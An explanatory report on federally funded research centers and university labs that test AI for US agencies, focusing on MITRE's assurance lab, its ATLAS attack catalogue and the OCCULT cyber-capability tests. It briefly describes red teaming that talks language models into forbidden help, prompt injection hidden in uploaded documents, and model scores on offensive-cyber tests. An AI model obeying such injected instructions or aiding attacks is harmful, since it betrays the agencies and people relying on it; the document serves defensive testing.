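# Federally funded research centers and university-affiliated laboratories as hosts of restricted AI assurance work

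## What these research centers are and the rules they work under

Suppose a US intelligence office wants to buy software that finds missile launchers in satellite pictures. Someone must first test it on the real pictures, which are secret. The office has analysts who know launchers but almost nobody who knows how to test machine-learning software. The company that built the system would be willing to run the tests, but it has an interest in making the sale. A rival company has the skills, but it would get a close look at a competitor's product and the government's pictures. The remaining option is a private research center that works almost entirely for federal agencies, has no product of its own to sell, employs people with security clearances, and may not bid against companies for ordinary government contracts.

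Most of these centers are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An FFRDC does research for a government agency, called its sponsor, but a contractor runs the center and employs its staff. A smaller group, the university-affiliated research centers (UARCs), work on similar terms for the Defense Department, which since Executive Order 14347 also uses the name Department of War. Five organizations that run such centers test or study AI for the government. MITRE, a non-profit company, has six FFRDCs, and RAND, a non-profit policy research institute, has four. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute (SEI); both are FFRDCs. The Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) of Johns Hopkins University is a UARC. Critics and defenders have argued for decades over whether agencies should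 rely on such centers.

*Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a background paper that the Congressional Research Service updated in May 2026, counted 41 FFRDCs with 12 sponsoring or co-sponsoring agencies. In fiscal year 2024 the government paid for more than $31 billion of research and development at these centers. That was 17% of all the research and development it financed in the country, up from 5% in 1953 and 12% in 1988. Most of the money did not go to the five organizations above. Gallo's center-by-center figures add up to about two thirds of the total for the Energy Department's 16 laboratories, which include Los Alamos and Sandia, and about $4.1 billion, or 13%, for the 12 FFRDCs that MITRE, RAND, MIT and Carnegie Mellon run. None of these totals separates AI from other work, so they don't show how much AI testing the centers do. Between 2007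 and 2024 the share of basic research in federally funded FFRDC work fell from 38% to 21%, while applied research rose from 25% to 40%.

The model dates from the Second World War, when civil-service rules on pay and recruitment made it hard for the government to hire the scientists it needed, but contractors could hire them. Gallo lists Lincoln Laboratory among the wartime creations. *FFRDCs*, a primer by MITRE, which operates such centers and has an obvious interest in the subject, dates the laboratory to 1951 and names MIT's wartime Radiation Laboratory as its forerunner. RAND has run what is now Project Air Force since 1946. The government called these bodies Federal Contract Research Centers until 1967, and their number peaked at 74 in 1969. Some later left the category, including APL, which became a UARC. A 1984 policy letter from the White House's procurement office set out how agencies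 should govern the remaining centers, and its principles became part of the federal purchasing rules in 1990.

### The bargain in the acquisition rules

Those purchasing rules are the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs how agencies buy goods and services. Under its section *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, long numbered FAR 35.017, an FFRDC exists to meet a lasting, specialized need for research or development that neither the agency's own staff nor its ordinary contractors could meet as well. Under the rest of the section, the center gets unusual access and a long relationship with its sponsor in exchange for giving up most of the freedom of an ordinary business.

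An agency with secret data would want an FFRDC because of the access the center is allowed. An FFRDC may see government and supplier data beyond what a normal contractor sees, "including sensitive and proprietary data," and may use government employees, facilities and equipment. Access to supplier data matters for AI because testing a commercial model may require the company's own technical information as well as the agency's, and companies do not readily give that information to competitors. The rule does not settle how much of a given model a center will see, which depends on what the company has agreed to give the government and on what terms.

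In exchange, the center must operate in the public interest "with objectivity and independence," be free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. An organizational conflict of interest is a business interest or relationship that could bias the organization's advice or give it an unfair advantage. For instance, a firm that sells image-recognition software would have one if it evaluated a competitor's product. This part of the rule does not require a center to tell the public what it found.

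The Defense Department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* bars the department from funding a defense FFRDC if one of the center's directors or trustees also sits on the board of a for-profit defense contractor, unless the department has approved the center's conflict-of-interest policy for board members. The FAR allows universities, non-profits and industrial firms to run FFRDCs, but according to MITRE, the Defense Department accepts only non-profits.

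Then there is the bar on competing with industry. A center may not use its privileged access to compete with private companies, and it may not answer a federal request for proposals against them, except to bid for the job of running an FFRDC. MITRE treats this bar as the feature that most sharply separates FFRDCs from commercial contractors. It has gaps, all of them deliberate:

- It does not reach the parent organization's other activities. MIT and Carnegie Mellon can compete for research money as universities while their FFRDCs cannot.
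- An FFRDC may work for an agency other than its sponsor if private companies cannot supply the work. The usual legal route is the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency buy services from another.
- Lincoln Laboratory and SEI may respond to solicitations for programs that promote research, development, demonstration or the transfer of technology. DoD names them, with one other center, as defense FFRDCs that function primarily as research laboratories, and the permission rests on a 1994 statute.

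Because of the last of these, two of the five organizations can seek new work somewhat more freely than the general description of an FFRDC suggests.

Each center also has a sponsoring agreement that sets its purpose and limits. Schwabe's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting*, a law firm's line-by-line comparison of the older FAR text with its 2025 replacement, lists what every agreement must cover. It must include a clear statement of the center's mission, the ban on competing, and rules on whether and how the center may accept outside work. The parties must also agree on what happens to any retained earnings and how they will divide assets and debts if the relationship ends. The agreement may last up to five years, and after a review the sponsor may renew it for up to five years at a time.

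Sponsors have tended to renew these contracts repeatedly. One Energy Department center, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, has operated under the same contract since 1964, and MITRE has run the aviation administration's research center since 1990. The drafters wanted this continuity so that good people would join and stay, and so that the center would know its sponsor's needs and could respond quickly. Before each renewal, the sponsor must conduct what MITRE describes as a comprehensive review of the quality of past work, the continuing need for the center, its cost-effectiveness, and its ability to stay objective and independent. The head of the sponsoring agency makes the final decision, and so judges whether the center has remained independent of that same agency. Later audits of oversight have addressed this circularity in several ways.

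Setting up a new center, or changing the basic purpose of an existing one, takes more steps. The sponsor must

1. verify that no existing source can meet the need effectively;
2. publish a notice at least 90 days before the contract action and ask for comments, unless a law requires the action;
3. make sure the government has the expertise to evaluate the center's work objectively;
4. notify the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; and
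5. put controls in place so that the government pays reasonable costs.

The third step is relevant to the intelligence office in the opening example. An agency may have outsiders test its AI because it has few testers of its own, but the rule is based on the assumption that someone in government can still tell good testing from bad. The check applies when an agency founds or redirects a center, not each time it assigns a task, so an existing center with a broad mission could take on AI testing without a new check.

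Another federal policy explains why agencies use these centers close to their own decisions. It reserves "inherently governmental" work for government employees but lets contractors do "closely associated" work under special safeguards. MITRE cites a 2011 letter from the procurement office that allows FFRDCs and UARCs to do closely associated work, including technical evaluation of bids and advice to the boards that choose contractors. In the opening example, a center could test three competing image-recognition products and report which performed best, but a government official would still have to choose one.

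### Which version of the rule applies

These provisions exist in two versions as of 2026. In 2025, Executive Order 14275 started a rewrite of the whole FAR, known as the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul, to keep only what is required by statute or needed for sound purchasing. The FAR Council, the interagency body that writes the regulation, posted its new text for research contracting on July 24, 2025 (*New Model Deviation Text Posted*, 2025). The new text turned section 35.017 and its seven numbered subsections into a separate subpart, FAR 35.4. Definitions are now at 35.401, general policy at 35.402 and sponsoring agreements at 35.403. The sections after that, up to 35.409, cover how centers are founded, used, reviewed and closed, and the government's master list of them.

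Amending the FAR normally takes a formal rulemaking with public comment. For the new text, the council published model wording first, and agencies adopted it through "class deviations," which are instructions to their contracting officers to depart from the published regulation. DoD ordered its officers to use the new Part 35 instead of the codified text from February 1, 2026, until the department rescinds the order or the change enters the permanent rules. The Department of Commerce (2025), the parent of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), moved the start date for its own deviations to January 15, 2026.

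The formal rulemaking came afterwards. The White House budget office announced the first batch of proposed rules in June (OMB, 2026). The proposal that includes Part 35 followed on September 18, with comments due by October 19. The law firm Wiley, in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, noted that the proposals set no date for final rules and that virtually all federal agencies had already adopted the model text. So for defense and Commerce contracts, subpart 35.4 in practice displaces the older codified text at 35.017. Much of the literature still cites the old number, as Gallo did in May 2026.

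Little of substance has changed for the centers themselves. The definition of a sponsor, the five-year term, and the duties of objectivity and disclosure are the same. The policy paragraph now states that FFRDCs "must not" use their privileged access to compete with the private sector, whereas before it stated that this was "not the Government's intent." The change is smaller than it looks because sponsors already had to prohibit such competition outright in the sponsoring agreement or in their own policies.

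### Three types of center

The Defense Department sorts FFRDCs into three types, and the National Science Foundation, which keeps the master list, uses the same scheme. The 26 research and development laboratories invent, prototype, and demonstrate new technology and pass it on to industry. The ten study and analysis centers produce analysis and advice for officials who set policy and strategy. The five systems engineering and integration centers help agencies put together complicated technical systems by comparing designs, writing technical requirements, working out how parts connect, and testing and verifying performance.

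MITRE runs four of the five systems engineering centers, and RAND runs four of the ten study and analysis centers. The table uses Gallo's spending figures, which cover federally funded research and development in fiscal year 2024.

| Organization and center | Sponsor | Type | Spending, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE: National Security Engineering Center | Defense Department | Systems engineering | 1,431.7 |
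| MITRE: Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury, Veterans Affairs and Social Security Administration | Systems engineering | 281.2 |
| MITRE: Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Homeland Security | Systems engineering | 250.3 |
| MITRE: CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare | Health and Human Services | Study and analysis | 248.8 |
| MITRE: Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Transportation | Laboratory | 163.8 |
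| MITRE: National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | NIST | Systems engineering | 23.6 |
| MIT: Lincoln Laboratory | Defense Department | Laboratory | 1,360.6 |
| Carnegie Mellon: Software Engineering Institute | Defense Department | Laboratory | 147.4 |
| RAND: Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | Homeland Security | Study and analysis | 77.6 |
| RAND: National Defense Research Institute | Defense Department | Study and analysis | 71.5 |
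| RAND: Project Air Force | Defense Department | Study and analysis | 47.8 |
| RAND: Arroyo Center | Defense Department | Study and analysis | 37.7 |
| Johns Hopkins: Applied Physics Laboratory | Defense Department (Navy) | UARC, outside the three types | not in the FFRDC survey |

Of the three official descriptions, only the one for systems engineering centers explicitly mentions testing. The labels are at best a rough guide to which centers do testing, because a laboratory that builds a new AI system has to test it, and one that studies software will eventually study how software fails. The labels better indicate what a center will produce. A study and analysis center such as Project Air Force mostly gives its sponsor analysis and advice, while Lincoln Laboratory can deliver a prototype.

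The centers also differ widely in size. MITRE's six centers together spent about $2.4 billion in federal research money, roughly ten times as much as RAND's four. NIST sponsors only one FFRDC, and at $23.6 million it is one of the smallest on the list.

### How a university-affiliated center differs

APL does much the same kind of work as Lincoln Laboratory, but it is a UARC, which has a different legal basis. No federal statute defines a UARC, and the category is based on Defense Department policy, chiefly a 2010 management plan. A military service, defense agency or other part of the department sponsors each of the 15 UARCs. A UARC typically gets more than $6 million a year from its sponsor without competition. In fiscal year 2023, federal agencies' commitments to individual UARCs ranged from $355,000 to $963 million.

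A UARC resembles an FFRDC in most respects, including a long-term relationship with its sponsor, access to sensitive information, and a duty to stay objective and free of conflicts of interest. Gallo lists three main differences: a UARC must belong to a university, must have education as part of its mission, and has more freedom to compete for public and private research contracts. That freedom weakens the trade that defines an FFRDC, because a laboratory that may bid against companies is more likely to come into conflict with them. An agency that asks a UARC to test a company's AI system therefore has more reason to check what else the laboratory is bidding for than if it asked an FFRDC.

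The primary sponsor of a defense FFRDC must approve every piece of work before it goes on contract. The part of the department that sponsors a UARC oversees both policy and contracts but does not actively approve each task in the same way. For APL, that sponsor is the Navy. The under secretary for research and engineering approves a new UARC only after a review of the need and a competitive selection.

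### Limits that Congress sets

Congress places two restrictions on the Defense Department's FFRDCs that it does not place on those of other departments. One is a ban on the department establishing new FFRDCs, which Congress has included in the defense spending law every year since 1993. The current version is section 8026 of Public Law 119-75. While the ban stands, the department could not create an FFRDC devoted to testing AI. It would have to give the job to one of its ten existing centers or to a UARC, or rely on a center that another department sponsors.

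The same section caps the "staff years of technical effort" that defense FFRDCs may spend on work for the department each year. Congress sets the total, and the department divides it among its centers. A staff year measures people's time, but because each one costs money, the cap also limits each center's funding. The cap is meant to make officials choose what they most need from an FFRDC and leave the rest to other contractors.

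Defense officials told the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, in 2018 that demand for FFRDC work significantly exceeded the cap and that they put some work off to later years. AI testing at these centers therefore competes for staff time with radar, satellites, logistics and the department's other work, and a bigger AI budget would not by itself buy more of that time. However, the cap excludes work that a defense center does for other agencies, and it does not apply to APL, which is not an FFRDC. The Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advises the department, wrote in 2016 that it was "not clear how much rigor" went into dividing up the allowance.

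### What AI assurance covers

The work in the opening example is called AI assurance, which means gathering and judging evidence that an AI system will work as intended, at an acceptable level of risk, in a given use. A program that finds launchers well enough to suggest pictures for an analyst to look at may be far too unreliable to choose targets. The same evidence might therefore lead to different verdicts for the two uses, so a statement that a model "passed" means little unless it specifies the use.

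The evidence comes from five activities. The terms overlap in practice, and people often group the first four as "test, evaluation, verification and validation," but each activity is used to answer a different question.

*Testing* means running the system on chosen inputs under known conditions and recording the output. For the launcher software, testers might give it 1,000 pictures, 100 of which contain a launcher, and count the hits and false alarms.

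*Evaluation* is the judgment about those numbers. Suppose the program finds 95 of the 100 launchers and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 pictures without one. Almost half of the 185 pictures it flags contain no launcher, even though it finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags only 10% of the empty pictures. In real use, launchers will be much rarer than one picture in ten. If one picture in 1,000 contains a launcher, the same error rates give roughly 100 false alarms for every launcher found. Whether analysts can handle that many false alarms depends on their working day, so it can't be judged from the test alone.

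*Verification* checks whether the system meets its written specification, for example a 95% detection rate and an answer within two seconds. *Validation* checks whether a system that meets the specification also meets the need. A product can pass verification and still fail in the field because the specification left out snow, camouflage nets or a new type of launcher.

In *red teaming*, people act as adversaries and look for ways to make a system fail. They might paint a launcher in patterns that hide it from the software, or tamper with the pictures used to train the software. With a general-purpose language model, they may instead try to talk the model into giving help that its maker meant it to refuse. Testers rely heavily on red teaming for such models because nobody can write a complete specification for a system that will answer almost any question. A failed attack is only weak evidence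 that the system is sound, since the attackers may have lacked time or imagination.

### Three kinds of restriction

Much of this work is restricted, which here means that the people doing it cannot freely share the data, methods or results. Three reasons are common, and they differ in who imposed the restriction and who can lift it.

*Classified* information is information that officials have formally marked because its release would damage national security. Only people who have a clearance and need the information for their work may see it, and only in approved places and on approved networks. Only the government, not the research center, can declassify it.

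*Controlled unclassified information*, or CUI, is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect or to share only with certain people. It includes some export-controlled technical data and many details of weaknesses in government computer systems. Readers need a lawful government purpose but not a security clearance, and a center cannot simply post CUI on its website.

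*Proprietary* information belongs to a company. In AI, this can include a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), its training data, or the safety measures around it. Contracts and trade-secret law protect this information, and releasing it normally requires the company's consent. An agency willing to publish a test result may be unable to because the company granted access on the condition that the agency keep the result confidential.

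A single project can involve all three. In the launcher case, the pictures are classified, the office's notes on its computer network may be CUI, and the model's weights are the vendor's property. The findings can be more sensitive than any of these inputs. Good testing will produce a list of the pictures on which the software fails, and that list is also a guide to hiding launchers from it.

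## How MITRE tests AI systems for federal agencies

MITRE began in 1958 as a non-profit adviser to the government on large technical systems, and its early work was on the country's first air defense system. Its six centers now work for agencies across the government, including Health and Human Services, NIST, and the Defense Department, which sponsors the largest center. MITRE's *R&D Centers* also lists the Internal Revenue Service and the Department of Commerce as sponsors of the Center for Enterprise Modernization.

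In October 2024, NIST renewed the contract for its center, which MITRE calls the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, for five years (Business Wire, 2024). In August 2025, the Air Force extended its contract for the defense center without competition, with a ceiling of $583.9 million for work through September 2026 (EnvZone, *$583.9M Air Force Contract to MITRE for Federally Funded R&D Center Operations*, 2025). An agency that wants an AI product tested may therefore already have a MITRE contract it can use and MITRE engineers who know its computer systems.

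### The lab in McLean

MITRE opened its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab on March 25, 2024, at its headquarters in McLean, Virginia. The lab's head, robotics engineer Miles Thompson, told Bloomberg (2024) that the company built it because staff were getting so many one-off requests to assess AI products. The lab has room for 50 people and can connect 4,000 more remotely. Staff can rearrange the space to imitate a particular workplace, and they use it for red teaming, evaluating language models and watching how people work with an AI system.

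In slides from that August, MITRE (2024) listed two experiment rooms with recording equipment and a protected environment for trying out language models. The lab can also use the Federal AI Sandbox, a cluster of 248 Nvidia H100 chips large enough to train models for federal use. The lab offers three services: finding the risks of a planned AI system, measuring them, and advising on how to manage them. At the opening, MITRE (2024) described the customers as "Federal agencies, and soon private companies."

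The August slides summarized three completed cases, which involved a microscope, identity checks and a hospital robot. In the first, a company had added AI to a microscope to speed up cancer diagnosis. MITRE wrote software to reproduce the poor focus, bad lighting, color distortion and dark edges that occur in real laboratory images. The system had trouble identifying possible cancer cells in the altered images, and MITRE gave the company a report suggesting more work before any clinical use. The second case was a review of systems that check identity documents at places such as airports. It found that face matching could work less well for some demographic groups and that forged data could fool the document checks.

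None of the three summaries names a federal agency as the customer, although agencies were the lab's first intended users. Some of MITRE's AI work for agencies is documented elsewhere. In *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD*, Pomales, Morris-King and colleagues (2024) presented a method for planning tests of military AI using digital models of the whole system, and named the Pentagon's developmental testing office as the sponsor. The paper does not report how any particular military system performed.

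Since 2024 MITRE has mostly promoted the lab as a model for others. The University of Massachusetts opened a healthcare AI assurance lab on the same blueprint in April 2024, and in May 2025 MITRE (2025) asked the White House to support a network of such labs, each for one sector of the economy. In August 2026 its chief executive, Mark Peters, argued in MITRE's *Activating the National Vision for Science* (2026) that independent testing makes it possible for the government to adopt AI widely. He may well be right, but MITRE has an interest in the claim because it provides such testing.

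### The assurance process, step by step

MITRE's definition of "AI assurance" is a little broader than the one given earlier because it includes managing the risks that testers find. *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into four steps: discover what could go wrong in a given use, rank those risks, evaluate them, and manage them. As they work, testers fill in an assurance plan, which stays with the system for as long as the agency uses it.

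Suppose a benefits agency wants to use a language model to summarize disability claim files, which can run to hundreds of pages. The model would draft a two-page summary for the employee who decides the claim.

The testers first meet with the developers, the claims staff and people who represent claimants to establish what the summary is for, which other systems the model connects to, and how people might misuse it. The group might worry that the summary could leave out a medical record or include a diagnosis that is not in the file. They might also worry that someone could hide instructions to the model in an uploaded document, or that busy employees might stop opening the files, which would be a problem even with a very good model. MITRE's lab has a standard protocol for these sessions and a searchable collection of measures, data sets and earlier investigations.

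The testers then start the plan. They record who will do each task, who will approve it and by when, and which of the agency's own AI policies apply. They also describe the system and write its requirements, each of which must be testable. For example, they could write "At least 98% of summaries list every medical record in the file" instead of "Summaries should be accurate."

Next they estimate how harmful and how likely each risk is, mostly by asking experts and running quick trials. Robbins and colleagues put particular weight on the agency's mission at this step. For example, the agency needs to know how often something a language model makes up would change the result of a disability claim. A missing medical record would rank well above an awkward sentence, near the top of the list, because it could cost a claimant money and the employee would have no reason to suspect a problem.

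Most of the measuring happens in the third step. MITRE recommends testing each component, then the whole system, then the system with its users, and then the system in real working conditions. Suppose the testers run the model on 500 closed claims whose contents they already know, and 30 summaries leave out a record. The resulting 94% completeness rate falls short of the requirement, but 24 of the 30 failures come from the 100 files with handwritten notes. The model's summaries are complete for only 76% of those files, compared with 98.5% of the 400 typed files, which meets the requirement. The testers also delete a record from each of 40 good summaries and give them to claims staff, who notice only 10 of the gaps, so the agency can't count on its employees to catch what the model misses.

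The fourth step is to decide what to do about each risk. The agency could keep handwritten files away from the model, link every line of the summary to its source page, and train staff to check the links. The testers would then repeat the tests, since a fix can introduce new faults. If the agency handles 10,000 typed claims a month and the error rate stays at 1.5%, about 150 summaries a month will still lack a record. The testers write that figure into the plan, but the process has no rule for whether it is too high, so an agency official has to decide. Robbins and colleagues accept that some of the people affected may find the remaining risk too high.

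The plan also specifies who will monitor the system in the years after launch, how staff should report problems, how to track which version is running, and which changes should trigger a new assessment. For the claims model, the agency might compare 200 summaries a month with the files they summarize and repeat the 500-claim test whenever the vendor updates the model.

### How well the process has worked

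The hospital robot is the only pilot that Robbins and colleagues described in detail. It finds a patient's room, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record. The team worried most that the robot might mistake one patient for another or get lost. They redesigned the software so that a mix-up would require several unlikely failures at once, and added a second positioning system to check the first. Because the new parts could fail in new ways, the team repeated the process and listed 58 risks. Tests in simulation, on the robot and with human participants indicated that the risks were adequately controlled, although the team still found parts to improve.

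The pilot has two weaknesses as evidence of how the process would serve an agency. MITRE had written the robot's software itself, so it was checking its own product. The team also drafted the parts of the plan on monitoring and maintenance but did not put them into practice. It is still unclear whether a busy agency would keep up the monthly checks, and this matters for a system that changes with every vendor update.

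Testers may stop after any of the four steps, so a vendor's claim that "MITRE assessed our product" could refer to anything from a few meetings to a full set of tests. Robbins and colleagues found that the report from the first step was useful by itself, so an agency can get an early warning with little effort.

A larger gap is the lack of an agreed standard for how much assurance a system needs, given the harm it could do. Robbins and colleagues compared this to the state of cybersecurity two decades earlier. A later MITRE publication, *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)* by Ward, Stanley and colleagues, counted more than 50 frameworks and over 500 reports on AI assurance but found no standard approach. Two agencies could therefore follow MITRE's steps faithfully and accept very different error rates for similar systems.

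Robbins and colleagues also doubted that it is useful, or even possible, to assure AI "in a general sense," apart from a particular use. That view is sensible for a claims model, but it fits poorly with the later proposal to have MITRE assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

MITRE's approach has some supporters in the Defense Department. Ariel Kapusta, who co-wrote the process paper, later published *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* with two officials from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (Kapusta, Jin and Teague, 2025).

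### A public catalogue of attacks and a private pool of incidents

A red team planning to attack the claims model can learn what other attackers have tried from ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a catalogue MITRE publishes for this purpose. It follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of hackers' behavior. Both sort attacks by tactic, which is what the attacker is trying to achieve at that point, and by technique, which is how. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), a MITRE research group funded by companies, explained that ATLAS draws on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. MITRE Engenuity (2024), a foundation that MITRE created, described a real case in which criminals got past a face-recognition check, sent false invoices and stole $77 million from the Shanghai tax authority.

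The ATLAS catalogue has grown quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, May 2026) reports that the latest phase of work added or updated more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 defenses and more than 20 case studies. Much of the new material covers language models and agents, which are AI systems that take actions on their own. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, and users can separate emerging threats from well-established ones. The team has also written code that imitates attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. In prompt injection, an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads, as in the example of the uploaded claims document.

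Testers can use ATLAS as a list of attacks to try. The benefits agency cannot use it to determine how likely each attack is or whether the claims model would withstand it. ATLAS also depends on people reporting their own incidents, and companies have obvious reasons to keep their AI failures private.

In October 2024, MITRE and more than 15 companies launched AI Incident Sharing, a system for reporting attacks and accidents that involve AI (MITRE, 2024). An organization that submits an incident can join the group that receives anonymized reports from others (IT Brew, 2024). This gives companies a reason to take part, but it also restricts the reports to members. Because members choose what to submit, even they can't use the reports to work out how common a given type of failure is.

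### OCCULT and language models as attackers

While ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, MITRE's OCCULT project tests how much AI could help someone attack ordinary computer networks. Work began in spring 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, and the results appeared in February 2025. In *OCCULT*, Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) wanted to improve on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player either breaks into a practice system or fails. Because an all-or-nothing score shows little about which parts of a real attack a model could help with, they designed a framework to which security experts can add tests, and tried it with three of their own.

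| Test | What the model has to do | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL) | Answer multiple-choice questions about real attackers' methods | DeepSeek-R1 got 91.8% of 183 questions right; Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o were close behind |
| BloodHound Equivalency | Study invented records of a network's accounts and permissions, and find routes an intruder could take | Mixtral 8x22B got 60% on simple tasks and did worse on complex ones |
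| CyberLayer | Act as the attacker in a simulated network | Llama and Mixtral models did markedly better than earlier models |

The exact scores in the first two rows come from GBHackers, a security news site. Kouremetis and colleagues themselves reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model anyone can download, scored over 90%, and that no model had reached that level on the test before. TACTL varies the details of its questions so that a model can't do well just by memorizing the answers.

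The three tests measure different things, and the headline score of 91.8% is the weakest of the three results as evidence of danger. A model that gets about 168 of 183 questions right knows a great deal about how attackers work, but it may still be unable to carry out an attack, which requires taking many steps in the right order and recovering when one fails. CyberLayer comes closer to testing that ability.

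Newer systems have since overtaken all of these models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), found that the AI agents of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. In RAND's earlier study, people with AI help did not do better than others by a statistically significant margin, and they almost never solved the harder tasks.

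The security company Irregular warned in *CyScenarioBench* that frontier models are gradually approaching the maximum scores on existing cybersecurity tests, making the scores less useful for measuring real risk. In early 2025, the top score on TACTL was less than 10 percentage points below the maximum. An agency could still use the OCCULT framework today, but it would need harder questions and longer simulated attacks.

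### The two NIST centers

On December 22, 2025, NIST announced that it was investing $20 million in two "AI Economic Security Centers" with MITRE. One is meant to make American manufacturers more productive, and the other to protect the country's critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. NIST did not say over what period it would spend the money. The total is a little less than NIST's cybersecurity FFRDC spent in fiscal year 2024.

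Despite their names, the centers exist mainly to develop AI tools, including agents, and get American industry to use them. They will also develop ways to evaluate the technology. NIST described its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that leads evaluations of US and foreign AI systems and has voluntary testing agreements with frontier developers. The award therefore did not put MITRE in charge of testing frontier models, but it gave MITRE a stake in the spread of AI tools in two industries where agencies might later ask it for a neutral opinion. In August 2026 MITRE was still describing the centers' goals, such as higher factory output and better protected infrastructure, and gave no results.

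### Who at MITRE works for private companies

In the microscope case, MITRE tested a product for the company that made it. This seems hard to reconcile with how MITRE promotes its research centers. In a December 2025 fact sheet, MITRE (2025) attributed the trust that government and industry place in FFRDCs to their "lack of commercial conflicts of interest."

The acquisition rules allow such work because their limits apply to the FFRDCs and not to the rest of MITRE, as long as each center is autonomous or a clearly separate operating unit. In its January 2026 profile, MITRE (2026) listed MITRE Labs, independent research, public-private partnerships and a "tech foundation" alongside the FFRDCs. The assurance process paper had five authors, all of whom worked in MITRE Labs. An FFRDC may also deal directly with companies in some ways, such as by licensing its technology or signing a cooperative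 research agreement.

The MITRE Engenuity foundation was MITRE's clearest attempt to keep private work apart. MITRE (2019) launched it as a distinct non-profit company with its own board and private funding. The separation was incomplete from the start, since two of the three directors MITRE named at the launch also held MITRE posts, one as vice chairman of its trustees and the other as its general counsel.

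Engenuity's first project was the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which has driven much of the recent growth of ATLAS. Companies fund the center, propose projects and choose which ones to join, according to its *2025 Impact Report*. Executives from member companies also sit on its advisory council. The members that contributed to ATLAS include Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Booz Allen Hamilton, all of which sell to the federal government. Engenuity's role in the center has become less visible. In 2024 the center's slides on its AI security project carried Engenuity's copyright notice. By May 2026 its ATLAS update carried the MITRE Corporation's, and the center described itself as privately funded and "operated by MITRE."

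Although the funding is separate, some of the staff are the same. Marissa Dotter co-wrote both the update on the company-funded ATLAS work and the OCCULT paper, which reports tests of commercial models. There is no sign that this overlap affected the results, and none of the developers named in the published OCCULT scores was among the companies that Cunningham and Dotter thanked.

The division is even less clear for the McLean lab. The opening announcement and the August 2024 slides do not name the part of MITRE that signs agreements with companies, and the slides do not state who paid for the microscope test. MITRE could have done it for a fee, under a cooperative research agreement, or with its own research money. A fee would raise the most concern, because it would make the company a customer.

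Suppose the microscope maker did pay MITRE, improved its product and then offered it to veterans' hospitals. Veterans Affairs, which co-sponsors one of MITRE's centers, might ask that center to compare the microscope with its rivals. MITRE would be judging a former customer's product and would know far more about it than about the others. Keeping the two payments in separate accounts would not help much. MITRE would need to put different people on the second job and tell Veterans Affairs about the first, which the FFRDC's duty of full disclosure to its sponsor should require anyway.

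Publishing the results is another safeguard, which MITRE already uses in a separate program called ATT&CK Evaluations. Security companies let MITRE run simulated attacks against their products, and MITRE posts the results for customers and competitors to examine, though it does not rank the companies. In the microscope case, by contrast, the company received the full report, and the public got a three-paragraph summary that did not name the company.

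## MIT Lincoln Laboratory's tools for testing military AI

MITRE helps agencies assess particular AI systems, whereas MIT Lincoln Laboratory mostly builds technology. According to the laboratory's *2025 Impact Report*, 60% of its programs that year involved prototype engineering, and the results included a low-cost drone interceptor and a system that tracks sailors' sleep. Its best documented work on AI testing is also a product, open-source software that lets test tools from different developers work together.

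### A restricted laboratory inside a university

The laboratory belongs to MIT but does most of its work at Hanscom Air Force Base, away from the Cambridge campus. Much of that work is classified, and MIT's *Export Compliance Management Plan* describes the laboratory's rules as significantly stricter than the campus's. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019) required all staff to be able to get and keep a security clearance as a condition of employment.

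MIT deliberately keeps Lincoln Laboratory separate from its campus. *In the Public Interest* (2002), a faculty committee's review of MIT's policy, recommended that no classified research take place on campus. The rules at the time already treated classified research on campus differently from classified research at the laboratory. The campus and the laboratory still work together on unclassified problems, for example in the AI Accelerator, a research program they run with the Department of the Air Force. But the laboratory placed only $7.8 million of orders with MIT in fiscal year 2025, about 1% of its subcontracts.

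The laboratory has 4,582 workers, including 441 subcontractors, and ended fiscal year 2025 with 893 active programs and $1.42 billion in contract obligations. The Defense Department supplied 94% of its funding. The laboratory breaks that funding down by mission area, such as space systems and communications, and does not list AI testing separately.

In April 2025, the Air Force renewed MIT's contract to run the laboratory, without holding a competition. MIT recovers its costs but earns no fee. The contract runs to March 2030, with an option to extend it to March 2035. Published values for the contract differ widely. ExecutiveGov's *MIT Books $12.2B Air Force Contract for Lincoln Lab R&D Center Operation* gave $12.21 billion, while the award notice copied by SAM Daily (2025) gave $26.3 billion. The larger figure probably includes the option years. It is consistent with an Air Force statement,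 reported by Collins in *Strategic Services' branch receives contracting unit award for 2025*, that the ten-year renewals for the laboratory and SEI totaled about $30 billion.

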